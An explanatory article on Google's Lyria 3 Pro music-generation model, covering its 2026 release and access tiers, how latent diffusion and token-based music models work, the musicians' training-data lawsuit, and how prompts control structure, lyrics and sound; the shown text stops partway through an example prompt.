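# Lyria 3 Pro: Google's Music Generation Model of March 2026

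## What did Google release in March 2026, and what followed?

Lyria 3 Pro is an AI model that generates songs of up to about three minutes, with lyrics, singing and instruments. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, developed it, and Google released it on 25 March 2026 in six of its products. Its successor, Lyria 3.5, appeared about four months later, on 29 July, and reached the Gemini app, Google's AI chatbot, on 4 September.

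Lyria 3 Pro is a text-to-music model that turns a user's written description into a finished audio recording. *A new way to express yourself*, Google's February 2026 post introducing the earlier Lyria 3, gives the example prompt "a comical R&B slow jam about a sock finding their match". A prompt can describe the genre, mood, tempo and kind of voice, and recent Lyria models also accept the user's own lyrics or a picture.

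Length is one rough measure of progress in music generation. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) explains that every second of music holds a great deal of information, that several voices and instruments often sound at once, and that models struggle to keep the music continuous across phrases and verses as a piece gets longer. A convincing 30-second clip is therefore easier to generate than a whole song, in which the last chorus should still sound like the first.

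### The first Lyria models, 2023 to 2025

Google DeepMind announced the first Lyria with YouTube on 16 November 2023. It was available mainly through Dream Track, an experiment for YouTube Shorts (short vertical videos) open to a small group of creators. A creator typed a topic, picked an artist from a menu and received a 30-second soundtrack. Lyria generated the words, the backing track and an imitation of the artist's voice together. The artists, including Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain, had agreed to take part. Google has since moved away from such imitation and says Lyria 3 takes an artist's name in a prompt only as broad inspiration.

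Alongside Dream Track, Google DeepMind showed tools for professional musicians. A producer could use them to turn a hummed melody into a horn line or beatboxing into a drum loop.

Google next offered Lyria to business customers. *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models* (Barkley, 2025) announced on 9 April 2025 that Google was adding Lyria to Vertex AI, the Google Cloud service companies use to build products on AI models. Google chose who could try it through an allowlist. Two weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) introduced Lyria 2 and Lyria RealTime, a separate model that produces a continuous stream of music for interactive use.

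Lyria 2 accepted only text as input and generated clips of up to 32.8 seconds, with a maximum of four per prompt, according to Google Cloud's technical specification, *Lyria 2*. Google Cloud's *Lyria* describes the output as instrumental. YouTube also used Lyria 2 for "Speech to Song", a tool that turns dialogue from a video into a musical soundtrack, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*.

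### Lyria 3 and ProducerAI, February 2026

Lyria became a mass-market product on 18 February 2026, when Google added Lyria 3 to the Gemini app as a beta. Anyone aged 18 or over could use it without a subscription, although subscribers had higher limits. It worked in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. Google released it on desktop first and on phones over the following days.

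Each track lasted 30 seconds. Users could start from a written prompt, a photo or a video, and the app added cover art from Nano Banana, Google's image model. According to Google, Lyria 3 improved on earlier Lyria models by writing lyrics itself, giving users more control over style, vocals and tempo, and producing more realistic and musically complex tracks. Google wrote that the goal "isn't to create a musical masterpiece" but to give people a fun way to express themselves.

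Google pitched the feature to workplaces and schools on the same day. Google's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026) suggests turning a "welcome to the team" email into a track or making instrumentals for a class presentation. Google also added Lyria 3 to Dream Track, which by then was available across the United States and opening to creators in other countries.

Six days later, on 24 February, Google followed with a tool for people who make music seriously. Roman (2026) announced in *ProducerAI* that the website of the same name was joining Google Labs, which runs the company's experimental products. ProducerAI users work on a song by chatting with an AI agent. They might ask for a simple beat, then more reverb, then a punchier bass, and the agent revises the song each time. The site ran on a preview version of Lyria 3, with other Google models handling chat,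 images and video, and was available worldwide with free and paid plans.

The makers of Riffusion, one of the first text-to-music apps, founded the service, according to MusicRadar's *Google's ProducerAI can create customized instruments and effects in your browser*. Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces* reports that Riffusion began as an open-source project that went viral in 2022, that the platform launched as ProducerAI in 2025, and that Google acquired it in February 2026.

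### Lyria 3 Pro, 25 March 2026

Five weeks after Lyria 3, Google released the longer version. Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*, the launch post, describes two main changes. The maximum length rose from 30 seconds to three minutes, and users could now name the parts of a song in the prompt: intros, verses, choruses and bridges. (A verse usually returns with new words, a chorus returns with the same ones, and a bridge is a contrasting passage that usually comes late in the song.)

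The two changes are related, because a 30-second clip has room for little more than one of these parts, while a three-minute song tends to wander without a plan. Google's explanation was that Lyria 3 Pro "better understands musical composition", but the launch post contains no test results to support this. The post also covers the hidden SynthID watermark in every track and Google's statement about its right to use the training material, both of which later became important.

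Google offered the model in six places, and the rules for access differed from one to the next.

| Place | What it is | Who could use Lyria 3 Pro there at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's AI chatbot | Paying subscribers first, and some business and education editions of Google Workspace |
| Google Vids | An app for making videos | Google Workspace customers, and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, with a rollout starting that week |
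| Vertex AI | Google Cloud's AI service for companies | Businesses, in public preview |
| Google AI Studio | A website where developers try out models | Developers |
| Gemini API | The interface through which other software calls Google's models | Developers |
| ProducerAI | The conversational music tool | Free and paid users worldwide |

ProducerAI was thus the only consumer product that offered Lyria 3 Pro for free from the first day. On Vertex AI, "public preview" means that any customer could use the model before its general release, which was broader access than under the 2025 allowlist. *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026) described the business offer in more detail on 7 April. Companies could choose between Lyria 3 Pro and a second model for short clips, each with its own name and price in the API.

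Google sells access to Lyria 3 Pro in the Gemini app in two ways. Individuals can buy one of three plans, Google AI Plus, Pro or Ultra, each with a larger allowance than the one before. The "Pro" in the plan's name is unrelated to the "Pro" in the model's name. Organisations get the app through Google Workspace, Google's office software suite, which comes in many editions.

According to Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026), the feature was available to organisations with the Standard or Plus editions of Business or Enterprise, or with any of three AI add-ons, one of them for education. Users had to be over 18, and the feature supported the same eight languages as Lyria 3. If an administrator had switched off the Gemini app for an organisation, music generation was off too. On 9 April, Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini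 app* (2026) extended the feature to the cheaper Starter editions, the main Education editions, nonprofits and the Frontline editions.

The sources disagree about whether individuals on AI Plus, the cheapest plan, had access at launch. The Workspace notice of 25 March names only the AI Pro and Ultra plans, and the notice of 9 April lists AI Plus among the new additions. But 9to5Google's *Gemini app now lets you create 3-minute songs with Lyria 3 Pro*, published on launch day, gives a daily limit for AI Plus. The launch post refers only to "paid subscribers". Plus subscribers probably had access from the start, and the Workspace notices, read mainly by administrators, were late to include them.

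### How many songs a day

9to5Google and Android Authority reported launch-day limits of 10 tracks a day for AI Plus, 20 for AI Pro and 50 for AI Ultra. Google's help pages confirm the AI Plus and AI Pro limits, but not the AI Ultra limit.

In mid-April, Google's help page on limits covered only 30-second tracks. By late May, it listed a limit of 100 full tracks a day for Ultra subscribers. The page also included an allowance for people without a plan.

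| Plan | Full tracks a day, press reports at launch | Full tracks a day, Google's help page in late May | 30-second tracks a day, same page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | none | 5 | 10 |
| Google AI Plus | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Google AI Pro | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Google AI Ultra | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The simplest explanation for the Ultra figure is that Google doubled the limit between March and May, since two outlets reported the same number at launch. The first row matters more to the product's history. In early April, a Google product page still listed three-minute songs for paying subscribers only and a 30-second limit for free users. Sometime in the following weeks, Google opened full-length songs to everyone, with much less publicity than the launch.

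From 17 May, Google also based the Gemini app's usage limits for adults on computing power. Each user has an allowance that refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly cap. Requests that need more computation use up the allowance faster, and Google lists music among the features that do this. AI Plus subscribers get twice the standard allowance, AI Pro subscribers get four times the standard allowance, and Ultra subscribers get 5 or 20 times the Pro allowance, depending on their plan.

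This kind of limit does not set a fixed number of songs, because a user's chats, images and videos also count toward it. The other help page still listed the daily figures in late May, after the change was due, so it is unclear how long they continued to apply to personal accounts.

Work accounts kept a daily limit for longer. In August, Google's help page for these accounts still listed 5 full tracks a day for the basic editions, 20 for the Standard and Plus editions of Business and Enterprise, and 30 or 50 for organisations that had bought one of the two larger AI add-ons.

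### From ProducerAI to Google Flow Music

In April 2026, about two months after ProducerAI came under Google, the company renamed it Google Flow Music to match Flow, its AI tool for filmmakers. 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’* reported the change along with new functions for reworking part of a song. A user could, for example, extend a quiet piano intro into a dubstep drop, try five versions of a guitar solo, or replace several choruses at once.

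Forsgren (2026), in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists*, confirms that this is the same service, calling it "Google Flow Music (formerly ProducerAI)" and recalling starting it with bandmates. The post, from 6 May, also names Lyria 3 Pro as the model behind the service. It mainly announced a partnership with Believe, a company that distributes and develops recording artists, and with TuneCore, Believe's self-release arm. Believe would offer Flow Music to its artists, and a selected group of them would meet Google's product team every week to give feedback.

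Google kept adding features to the service. On 19 May Google (2026) announced that users could highlight any part of a song and change only that part, for instance to translate the lyrics or restyle the beat. They could also make a "cover" of one of their own tracks, keeping the melody and structure but changing the style. Subscribers could direct a music video by conversation, using Google's new video model, Gemini Omni. Google released an iPhone app for adult users at the same time, with an Android version to follow.

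The next large change came on 24 July, when Google let users generate and edit songs inside Spaces, a feature of Flow Music that builds instruments, effects and small music apps from descriptions in ordinary language. The update also let users split a recording into stems, the separate parts, such as vocals or drums, that make up a mix. Music Business Worldwide saw this as a step towards Suno and Udio, the two best-known AI music services. Google was catching up in this respect, since both services had released editing workstations in 2025.

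By summer, people could use Lyria 3 Pro within the Gemini app, a general chatbot, or in Flow Music, a specialised editor powered by the model, with tools for revising a song after the first attempt. Google introduced the next model in Flow Music.

### Lyria 3.5 and the months since

On 29 July 2026 Google (2026) released Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music and claimed improvements in four areas:

- **Musicality:** melodies are richer, more complex and more natural.
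- **Lyrics:** the words are better, and they follow the prompt and the structure of the song more closely.
- **Vocals:** the singing is more realistic and expressive, with better pronunciation.
- **Control:** users can set the tempo and the duration more easily.

The announcement gives no benchmark scores or listening tests for any of the four, so they are the company's description of its own product. The list does not include greater length, as the maximum stayed at three minutes, but users could now request a particular length within that limit. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3.5*, lists a 60-second clip, a half-length track and a full three-minute song as examples.

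For five weeks, Lyria 3.5 was available only in Flow Music (McNeal, *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*, 2026). Google brought it to the Gemini app and the Gemini API on 4 September, and it was also available in AI Studio and Google Vids. According to Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026), all users worldwide could use it on the web and in the mobile app. The launch was more open than Lyria 3 Pro's, which began with paying subscribers, although free users had been able to make full-length songs since the spring.

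In the app, users could now pick a genre from a menu or describe one, and choose whether the track was vocal or instrumental and short or longer. New templates covered common requests such as background music and birthday songs.

Lyria 3.5 replaced Lyria 3 Pro for developers. According to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (2026), the API documentation listed two models for generating tracks: Lyria 3.5 for longer pieces, and the older Lyria 3 Clip, which always produces 30-second clips.

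Google has released no newer song model since then. In early December 2026, Google DeepMind still described Lyria 3.5 as its newest music generation model, and the three-minute maximum had not changed. According to the product page, Lyria was available in Flow Music, the Gemini app, Dream Track, Google Vids, AI Studio and Google's enterprise platform. Flow Music remained active under its new name. On 19 November, *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions* (Doyle, 2026) presented projects by artists from Google's latest residency programmes for the two Flow tools.

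## How does the model turn a prompt into a three-minute song?

Google has published little about how Lyria 3 Pro works. The main source is Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), a model card, which is a short document describing a model's design, uses and limits. Google released it the day Lyria 3 launched and updated it in March. It covers Lyria 3 "and subsequent versions", so it applies to Lyria 3 Pro too.

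### What the model card discloses

The card describes the architecture in one sentence: Lyria 3 "utilizes latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". In latent diffusion, the model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce latents, a compressed numerical version of the audio. A decoder then turns the latents into sound. "Temporal" probably means that the latents form a sequence in time, each covering a brief stretch of the recording.

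Google trained the model on audio with text captions "at different levels of detail", after removing duplicates and filtering the data for safety and quality. The training ran on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips.

The card also lists two kinds of later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, receives scores for them and learns to produce outputs that score higher. Lyria's scores came from "human and critic feedback". The card does not define "critic", but the term usually means a second model that grades outputs. The card lists both methods as risk mitigations, alongside dataset filtering and watermarking, so it is unclear how much Google used them to improve the music and how much to prevent unwanted outputs.

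The card omits most of what an engineer would need to rebuild the model. It does not give the number of parameters (the values a network learns), the hours of training audio, the degree of compression or the number of denoising steps. It also does not explain how the model turns lyrics into singing, or how it keeps a song coherent for three minutes, which was the main advance Google claimed in March. Such secrecy is common in the industry. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), Suno and Udio demonstrated full songs without publishing technical reports.

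### Latent diffusion step by step

Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Audio models, has published a system of the same general kind in far more detail. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 19,500 hours of audio, that generates up to 4 minutes 45 seconds of stereo music from a text prompt. The company followed it with *Stable Audio 3* (2026), but the 2024 paper is a good guide to the method. Google has not published the equivalent figures for Lyria.

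The system starts with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a waveform into latents, and the decoder turns latents back into a waveform. The developers train the two together, penalising differences between the original recording and the reconstruction. They then train the diffusion network, which works entirely on latents. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (2024), which describes the first Stable Audio, explains that this makes generation much faster than it would be on raw audio.

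To train the diffusion network, the developers take a real recording, encode it and mix the latents with random noise:

zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

Here z₀ is the clean latents, ε is random noise of the same size, and zₜ is their mixture at noise level t, which runs from 0 (clean music) to 1 (pure noise). The weights αₜ and σₜ set the shares of music and noise. Their squares add up to 1, so αₜ falls from 1 to 0 as σₜ rises from 0 to 1.

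The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to separate the noise from the music. Evans and colleagues train it to predict a particular combination of the two, v:

v = αₜ ε − σₜ z₀

The training process adjusts the network to make its average squared error as small as possible:

L = E ‖ v − f(zₜ, t, c) ‖²

L is the error, or loss, f is the network, and c is the set of conditions, which in this system are the caption and the length of the piece. The double bars and the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers in the latents, and E means the average over many recordings, noise samples and noise levels.

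Using v as the target makes the network always predict whichever part, noise or music, is harder to recover from its input. This is because v is close to the noise when the mixture contains little noise, and close to the music with its sign reversed when the mixture is almost pure noise. A prediction of v also gives an estimate of the clean music, since z₀ = αₜ zₜ − σₜ v.

To generate a piece, the system starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Each pass estimates the music, and the system moves the latents part of the way towards that estimate. Evans and colleagues use 100 steps. The decoder then turns the finished latents into a waveform.

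The prompt influences every step. A text encoder converts it into numbers, which feed into each layer of the network. The system strengthens their effect with classifier-free guidance. It makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

f* = f(zₜ, t, ∅) + w [ f(zₜ, t, c) − f(zₜ, t, ∅) ]

In this formula, f* is the prediction that the system uses, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance weight. The prompt has no effect when w = 0, and the result is the ordinary prediction when w = 1. Evans and colleagues set w to 7. If the network predicts a value of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. A higher weight usually makes the music follow the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less.

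### How captions affect what a prompt can do

A model can follow a prompt only if its training captions contained similar descriptions. Evans and colleagues built each caption from a random selection of a track's metadata, so a caption might give the mood and instruments but not the tempo. This lets users specify some properties and leave others open. Google's captions "at different levels of detail" may serve the same purpose.

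Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much captions matter in *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation*. They further trained one diffusion model on structured captions, with separate fields for attributes such as genre, mood, tempo and key. They trained some versions with every available field and others with fields randomly left out. Some captions described the whole track, and others described only the relevant passage. At generation time, a language model sorted the user's prompt into the same fields and filled in any that were missing.

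The version with full, track-level captions did best overall. On 586 instrumental examples, it improved on the original model by an average of 7.0% across four automatic measures of quality and fit to the prompt. The gain fell to 3.1% when the researchers left the blanks empty, and disappeared when they filled them with random values. The version with passage-level captions matched the prompt more closely but scored worse on one of the two measures of audio quality.

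These gains on short instrumental music are modest, and some of the difference could come from extra training that the original model apparently did not get. Still, the results suggest that a short prompt works better when another model expands it first.

Google's products do at least some conversion of this kind. The model card lists only text as an input. According to *Gemini’s Music Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Gemini app converts users' images and videos to text and passes the text to Lyria 3. Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* describes a similar arrangement for developers, in which Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, analyses a video and writes a music prompt for it. Google has not said whether Gemini also expands ordinary written prompts.

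### Why three minutes is harder than 30 seconds

Lyria 3 Pro produces stereo audio at 44.1 kHz, according to Google's *יצירת מוזיקה באמצעות Lyria 3*, the Hebrew edition of its music guide for developers. Google DeepMind gives the same format for Lyria 3.5. At this rate, each second of each channel contains 44,100 samples, or measurements of the sound wave. A clip and a full song therefore compare as follows:

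- 30 seconds: 30 × 44,100 × 2 = 2,646,000 samples
- 3 minutes: 180 × 44,100 × 2 = 15,876,000 samples

Stability AI's encoder turns each second of audio into 21.5 latent frames of 64 numbers each, so thirty seconds become 645 frames and three minutes become 3,870. The latents contain about one sixty-fourth as many numbers as the waveform. Google's encoder for Lyria could compress audio more or less than this.

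The number of frames matters because Stability AI's diffusion network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention operation compares every frame with every other frame, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, from about 416,000 for 645 frames to about 15 million for 3,870. Without compression, the 7.9 million time steps in a three-minute recording would produce about 63 trillion pairs, far too many to compute in practice.

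The total computation grows more slowly than this because much of the network's other work grows in proportion to length. Evans and colleagues report that one version of their model took 8 seconds to generate 3 minutes 10 seconds of music, and another took 13 seconds to generate 4 minutes 45 seconds. The second piece was 1.5 times as long and took about 1.6 times as long to generate. If attention accounted for all the work, the second piece would have taken 2.25 times as long.

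Compression also limits sound quality, because the decoder cannot restore detail that the latents do not contain. The first Stable Audio used 43 frames per second. Halving that number cut the attention pairs to a quarter, but the new autoencoder reproduced recordings slightly less accurately on two of three measures.

A diffusion model also needs a way to make songs of different lengths. Stability AI's model always fills a window of fixed size. If a user asks for two minutes, it generates two minutes of music followed by silence, which the software can trim. A two-minute piece therefore takes the same 13 seconds to generate as one that fills the whole window. Google has not explained how Lyria handles different lengths.

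### How a song stays coherent

With so few frames, the Stability AI model can generate a whole piece at once. This helps with coherence because the network can match an early chorus to a late one at every step. Evans and colleagues argue that musical structure emerges by itself if a model is trained on long enough pieces. They first trained theirs for 70,000 GPU hours on music of up to 3 minutes 10 seconds (a GPU is the type of chip most AI models run on), then for another 15,000 GPU hours on pieces of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds.

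Twenty-six music producers and researchers rated musical structure on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's longest pieces scored 4.0 and its two-minute pieces 3.5, while real two-minute recordings scored 4.3. MusicGen, a token-based model from Meta, scored 2.1 with pieces as long as the model's longest.

However, the researchers chose the samples themselves and included some "outstanding generations" by their own model. MusicGen's developers had also not trained it on pieces that long. The test is good evidence that this method can produce a well-structured piece, but it does not show how often the method does so.

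Google may have extended Lyria 3 from 30 seconds to three minutes in a similar way, by training it further on longer music, but other designs could achieve the same result. *SegTune* (2026) argues that song generators based only on diffusion still struggle with long-range coherence because a single network has to handle both the composition and the sound. Some newer systems therefore separate the two tasks. The model in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), for example, plans the music in symbolic form, much like a score, before it generates the audio.

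SongBloom, which *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) uses as a test case, alternates between predicting a few tokens that sketch the next passage and using diffusion to fill in its audio. It can generate songs of up to two and a half minutes.

Lyria may plan as well. According to Google's developer guide, the API always returns the song's lyrics and structure as text along with the audio. Part of the system may therefore write an outline before the audio model starts, which would help keep the verses and choruses in order. The guide does not confirm this, and the system could also produce the text at the same time as the audio or afterward.

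Lyrics are also difficult because each word has to fall at the right moment in the music. Stability AI's 2024 model does not take lyrics as input, so its singing sounds like a voice but has no intelligible words. The SegTune system uses a language model to estimate how long each line should last, aligns the lyrics with those timings and feeds them into the diffusion network along with the text prompt. Lyria 3 Pro must also align lyrics with the music, but Google has not described how it does this.

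### Music as a sequence of tokens

Some of Google's best-known music models instead represent music as audio tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses semantic tokens, at 25 per second, for the long-term structure of the piece and acoustic tokens, at 600 per second, for the details of the sound.

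MusicLM generates a piece in four steps:

1. MuLan, a model that gives similar representations to music and to text that describes it, converts the prompt into 12 tokens.
2. A transformer predicts the semantic tokens from the prompt.
3. Further transformers predict the acoustic tokens from the prompt and the semantic tokens, starting with the coarse features of the sound and then adding the fine ones.
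4. A decoder called SoundStream turns the acoustic tokens into audio.

Each prediction depends on the tokens before it. For the semantic tokens, the model learns the probability p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, m), where sₖ is the next token, s₁ to sₖ₋₁ are the earlier ones, and m is the prompt as encoded by MuLan.

SoundStream produces so many acoustic tokens because it describes each fiftieth of a second of audio with 12 codes. The first code gives a rough approximation, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error.

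*Live Music Models*, by Google DeepMind's Lyria Team (2025), adapts the token method for live performance. It presents Magenta RealTime, which anyone can download, and Lyria RealTime, which has the same general architecture but more controls. Magenta RealTime generates two seconds of music at a time, at 400 tokens per second, and uses only the previous ten seconds as context. Two and a half minutes into a song, it has no access to a chorus that ended at one minute. The Lyria Team acknowledges that both models can create melodies and chord progressions on their own but need the user's help to create longer song structures.

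| Representation | Units per second | Units in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stereo audio at 44.1 kHz | 88,200 samples | 15,876,000 |
| Stability AI's 2024 model | 21.5 latent frames | 3,870 |
| MusicLM, semantic tokens | 25 tokens | 4,500 |
| MusicLM, acoustic tokens | 600 tokens | 108,000 |
| Magenta RealTime | 400 tokens | 72,000 |

A latent frame of 64 numbers holds much more information than a single token, so the units are not equivalent. MusicLM's audio is also lower quality, in mono at 24 kHz. But the table helps explain why MusicLM plans a song with semantic tokens first, because 4,500 steps are much easier to keep consistent than 108,000.

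Token models vary in speed, despite their reputation for being slow. In Stability AI's tests, MusicGen took almost 13 minutes to generate 4 minutes 45 seconds of music, while the diffusion model took 13 seconds. Magenta RealTime, also a token model, generates 1.8 seconds of music per second on a powerful GPU.

A more basic difference is that a token model works from beginning to end. *DEMON* (2026) points out that Lyria RealTime does not revise tokens once it has generated them. This suits live performance, where the audience has already heard the music played so far. A diffusion model can keep adjusting the whole piece until the last step, which is more useful for making a finished song.

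### The musicians' account of Lyria 3

The musicians suing Google over Lyria's training data say Lyria 3 uses the token method. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which their law firm filed on 6 March, describes a "consistent technical architecture" in Google's published research: a codec converts recordings into tokens, a generator learns to predict them, and a text layer connects the generator to prompts. The complaint presents Lyria as the commercial product of this research. It quotes the model card on captions, data filtering and fine-tuning, but does not address the card's statement that Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion.

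The card is the better evidence on this point because it comes from the developer and concerns Lyria 3 itself, while the papers in the complaint concern earlier models. The complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Google tokenised the training recordings. Plaintiffs use this legal phrase for something they believe but cannot confirm first-hand.

Google's research was also more varied than the complaint suggests. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) lists Noise2Music, a 2023 system that shares four authors with MusicLM, as a diffusion model. The training method also seems to have changed. MuLan let Google train MusicLM's generator on audio without captions, but Google trained Lyria 3 on captioned audio.

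But the card does not rule out tokens altogether. *DiffRhythm+* also describes hybrid systems in which a language model plans the music and a diffusion model produces the sound, and a one-sentence description of Lyria could easily omit a planning stage. Google DeepMind's published credits for Lyria 3 are also inconclusive. They include Andrea Agostinelli, the first author of MusicLM, but also Hayk Martiros, who co-created Riffusion, which used diffusion. The credits support the complaint's claim that Lyria grew out of Google's earlier research, but not its claim about the method. Lyria 3 most likely generates its audio by diffusion, possibly with a token stage that Google has not disclosed.

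The distinction between a codec and a latent diffusion encoder may matter less for the lawsuit than for engineers. Both take in recordings and produce numbers that describe the sound, without the artist's name or the title from the original file. The complaint also alleges more broadly that Google converted recordings into "machine-readable representations", which would be true of either method. Knowing which method Google used wouldn't show whether it used these musicians' songs.

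Google's reply in court leaves the technical question unresolved. In a June memorandum asking the court to dismiss the case, Google (2026) argues that the complaint fails even if the court accepts its "untested allegations as fact". Because a motion to dismiss works from the plaintiffs' version of events, Google repeats their description of the training process without confirming it.

Google uses part of that description in its defence. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists lawsuit over Lyria 3 AI training*, Google argues that the musicians undermine their claim about "voiceprints" (data that identifies a person's voice) by also alleging that it removed artist-identifying metadata in the first step of training.

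## How does a user control structure, lyrics and sound?

Users control Lyria 3 Pro mainly through the text prompt, which can set the genre, tempo, section order and lyrics.

Lyria 3 works out a song's structure from the prompt before it generates any audio, according to Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3*, the English edition of the developer guide. The model card does not mention this planning stage. The guide also describes an internal "prompt rewriter" that interprets plain-language instructions, so the audio model probably receives something other than the user's exact words.

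The API does not return these intermediate steps, so if a song does not match an instruction, the user cannot be sure whether the rewriter dropped the instruction or the audio model failed to follow it. The lyrics and structure returned with the audio offer a partial clue.

### Genre, mood, instruments, key and tempo

Nguyen and Chinoy (2026), in *Ultimate prompting guide for Lyria 3 models*, suggest a prompt formula for Google Cloud customers: genre and style, mood, instruments, tempo and rhythm, vocal style and language, then lyrics. They write that a plain list of keywords also produces good songs, but that the formula gives more control.

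Users can specify a genre's period, such as early-1990s hip hop, or combine two styles, such as death metal and opera. Google's *Genera música con Lyria 3*, a longer Spanish edition of the developer guide, says that the model may not always capture regional styles such as Berlin techno. Users describe the mood with adjectives such as "nostalgic" or "aggressive".

If the prompt names no instruments, Lyria 3 uses the ones typical of the genre. A dance track will not include a saxophone, for example, unless the user asks for one. Users can also describe how the instruments should sound together, for instance by asking for a dirty, distorted bass line against crisp cymbals.

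The key is the group of notes on which a piece is based, such as G major or D minor. Major keys often sound brighter than minor keys. Tempo is the speed of the beat, usually measured in beats per minute (BPM). In March, Google claimed that the model follows tempo instructions, such as "fast" or "slow", with "high accuracy", but gave no figures. The developer guide also suggests exact values, such as 120 BPM.

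Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* describes one control outside the main prompt, a "negative prompt" that lists things to leave out, such as distorted guitar or sudden changes. Google Cloud does not specify which Lyria models accept it, and the developer guide for Lyria 3 Pro does not include it.

### Sections and timestamps

A user can set the order of a song with section tags in square brackets, such as [Intro], [Verse], [Chorus], [Bridge] and [Outro]. The user can place these tags above lyrics or link them with arrows to form a simple plan. A user can also describe the structure in ordinary sentences, for example by asking for tension before the chorus, a moment of silence, and then the full band.

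Users can also set exact times with timestamps. In one of Google's examples, a soft beat plays alone for ten seconds, piano and vocals enter at 0:10, the full band enters at 0:30, and the piano finishes alone from 0:50 to 1:00. A timestamp can also set the time of a single event, such as placing a drop (the moment a dance track's beat returns at full force) at 12 seconds.

Timestamps also control when the singing starts and stops, a feature that Google calls "time-aligned lyrics". Timestamps are useful for video, where the music may need to change with the scene. Nguyen and Chinoy suggest making a video with Veo, Google's video model, and then writing a Lyria 3 Pro prompt that matches the video's scene changes.

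Users can also set the intensity of each section. Google Cloud's example is a one-minute instrumental in five 12-second parts, with intensities of 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2 out of 10. The chorus is the fourth part, so it is slightly calmer than the third. Without that instruction, a model might well make the chorus the loudest part, as in many pop songs.

Google AI Studio offers two ways to enter these instructions. In text mode, the user describes the whole piece in ordinary language, including details such as tempo or key. In composer mode, the user builds the song section by section, giving each section a timing, an intensity and a description. Both modes require a paid API key.

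In Composer mode, users enter the same information that Google Cloud's structured prompts contain, so the mode may simply combine their entries into such a prompt. Google has not explained how the mode works.

### Lyrics, voices and languages

Lyria 3 Pro adds vocals and writes lyrics unless the user asks for something else. Google recommends specifying a subject for the lyrics, because otherwise the model infers one from the description of the music. Google also recommends asking for a repeated chorus if the song should have one.

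Users can supply their own lyrics by writing "Lyrics:" and putting the text below it, with section tags where needed. Words in parentheses become an echo or backing vocals, as in "Let's go (let's go)". Google advises keeping lyrics clearly separate from musical directions, presumably so the model doesn't sing the directions. Safety filters block prompts that request copyrighted lyrics or a particular artist's voice.

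Users can describe the singer by gender, vocal range and timbre (the character of the voice), such as a smoky female alto (a low voice) or a bright male tenor (a high voice). The delivery can change during the song, for instance from confident to quiet. The model can also generate speech, such as a conversation that leads into the first verse.

The lyrics normally follow the language of the prompt, so a French prompt produces French lyrics. Google's guides differ on whether users can request lyrics in another language. The English edition of the developer guide advises writing the prompt in the language of the lyrics, while the Spanish edition also allows an instruction such as "write the lyrics in French". Nguyen and Chinoy give an English prompt for a duet in which one singer uses English and the other French. They list the same eight languages that the Gemini app supported at launch.

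For music without singing, the user writes "instrumental" in the prompt. Google's own example is more emphatic: "Instrumental only, no vocals."

### Images as input

The API accepts up to ten images alongside a text prompt. On Vertex AI, users can also supply PDF files. According to Gupta and Miyara, reference images can guide the story, mood and style of a track. One of Google Cloud's sample prompts is for a modern Bollywood song whose lyrics and mood match the story in the attached pictures.

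This seems to conflict with the model card, in which Google DeepMind lists text as the only input. The card probably describes only the music model, while the API documentation describes a larger service in which another model first turns the images into text. *Gemini's Music Generator*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the Gemini app, supports this. Google writes on the app's later page for Lyria 3.5 that Gemini "will analyze the scene" in a photo, but does not describe what Gemini then passes to Lyria. Google has not explained how the API handles images.

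If this explanation is right, the music model never receives the picture itself, so a detail missing from the description cannot affect the song. A user who cares about a detail should therefore mention it in the prompt.

### A complete example

The following prompt for a two-and-a-half-minute song combines most of these controls. It is an untested example.

```
A warm, wistful folk-pop song about taking the last ferry home.
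96 BPM, four beats to the bar, in G major. Length: 2 minutes 30 seconds.
Acoustic guitar, upright bass, brushed drums and accordion.
A low, slightly husky female voice, singing in English.
```

[0:00 - 0:10] Intro: Acoustic guitar alone, no vocals. Intensity: 2/10
[0:10 - 0:30] Verse 1: The voice and the bass enter. Intensity: 3/10
[0:30 - 0:50] Chorus: Drums and accordion enter. Intensity: 6/10
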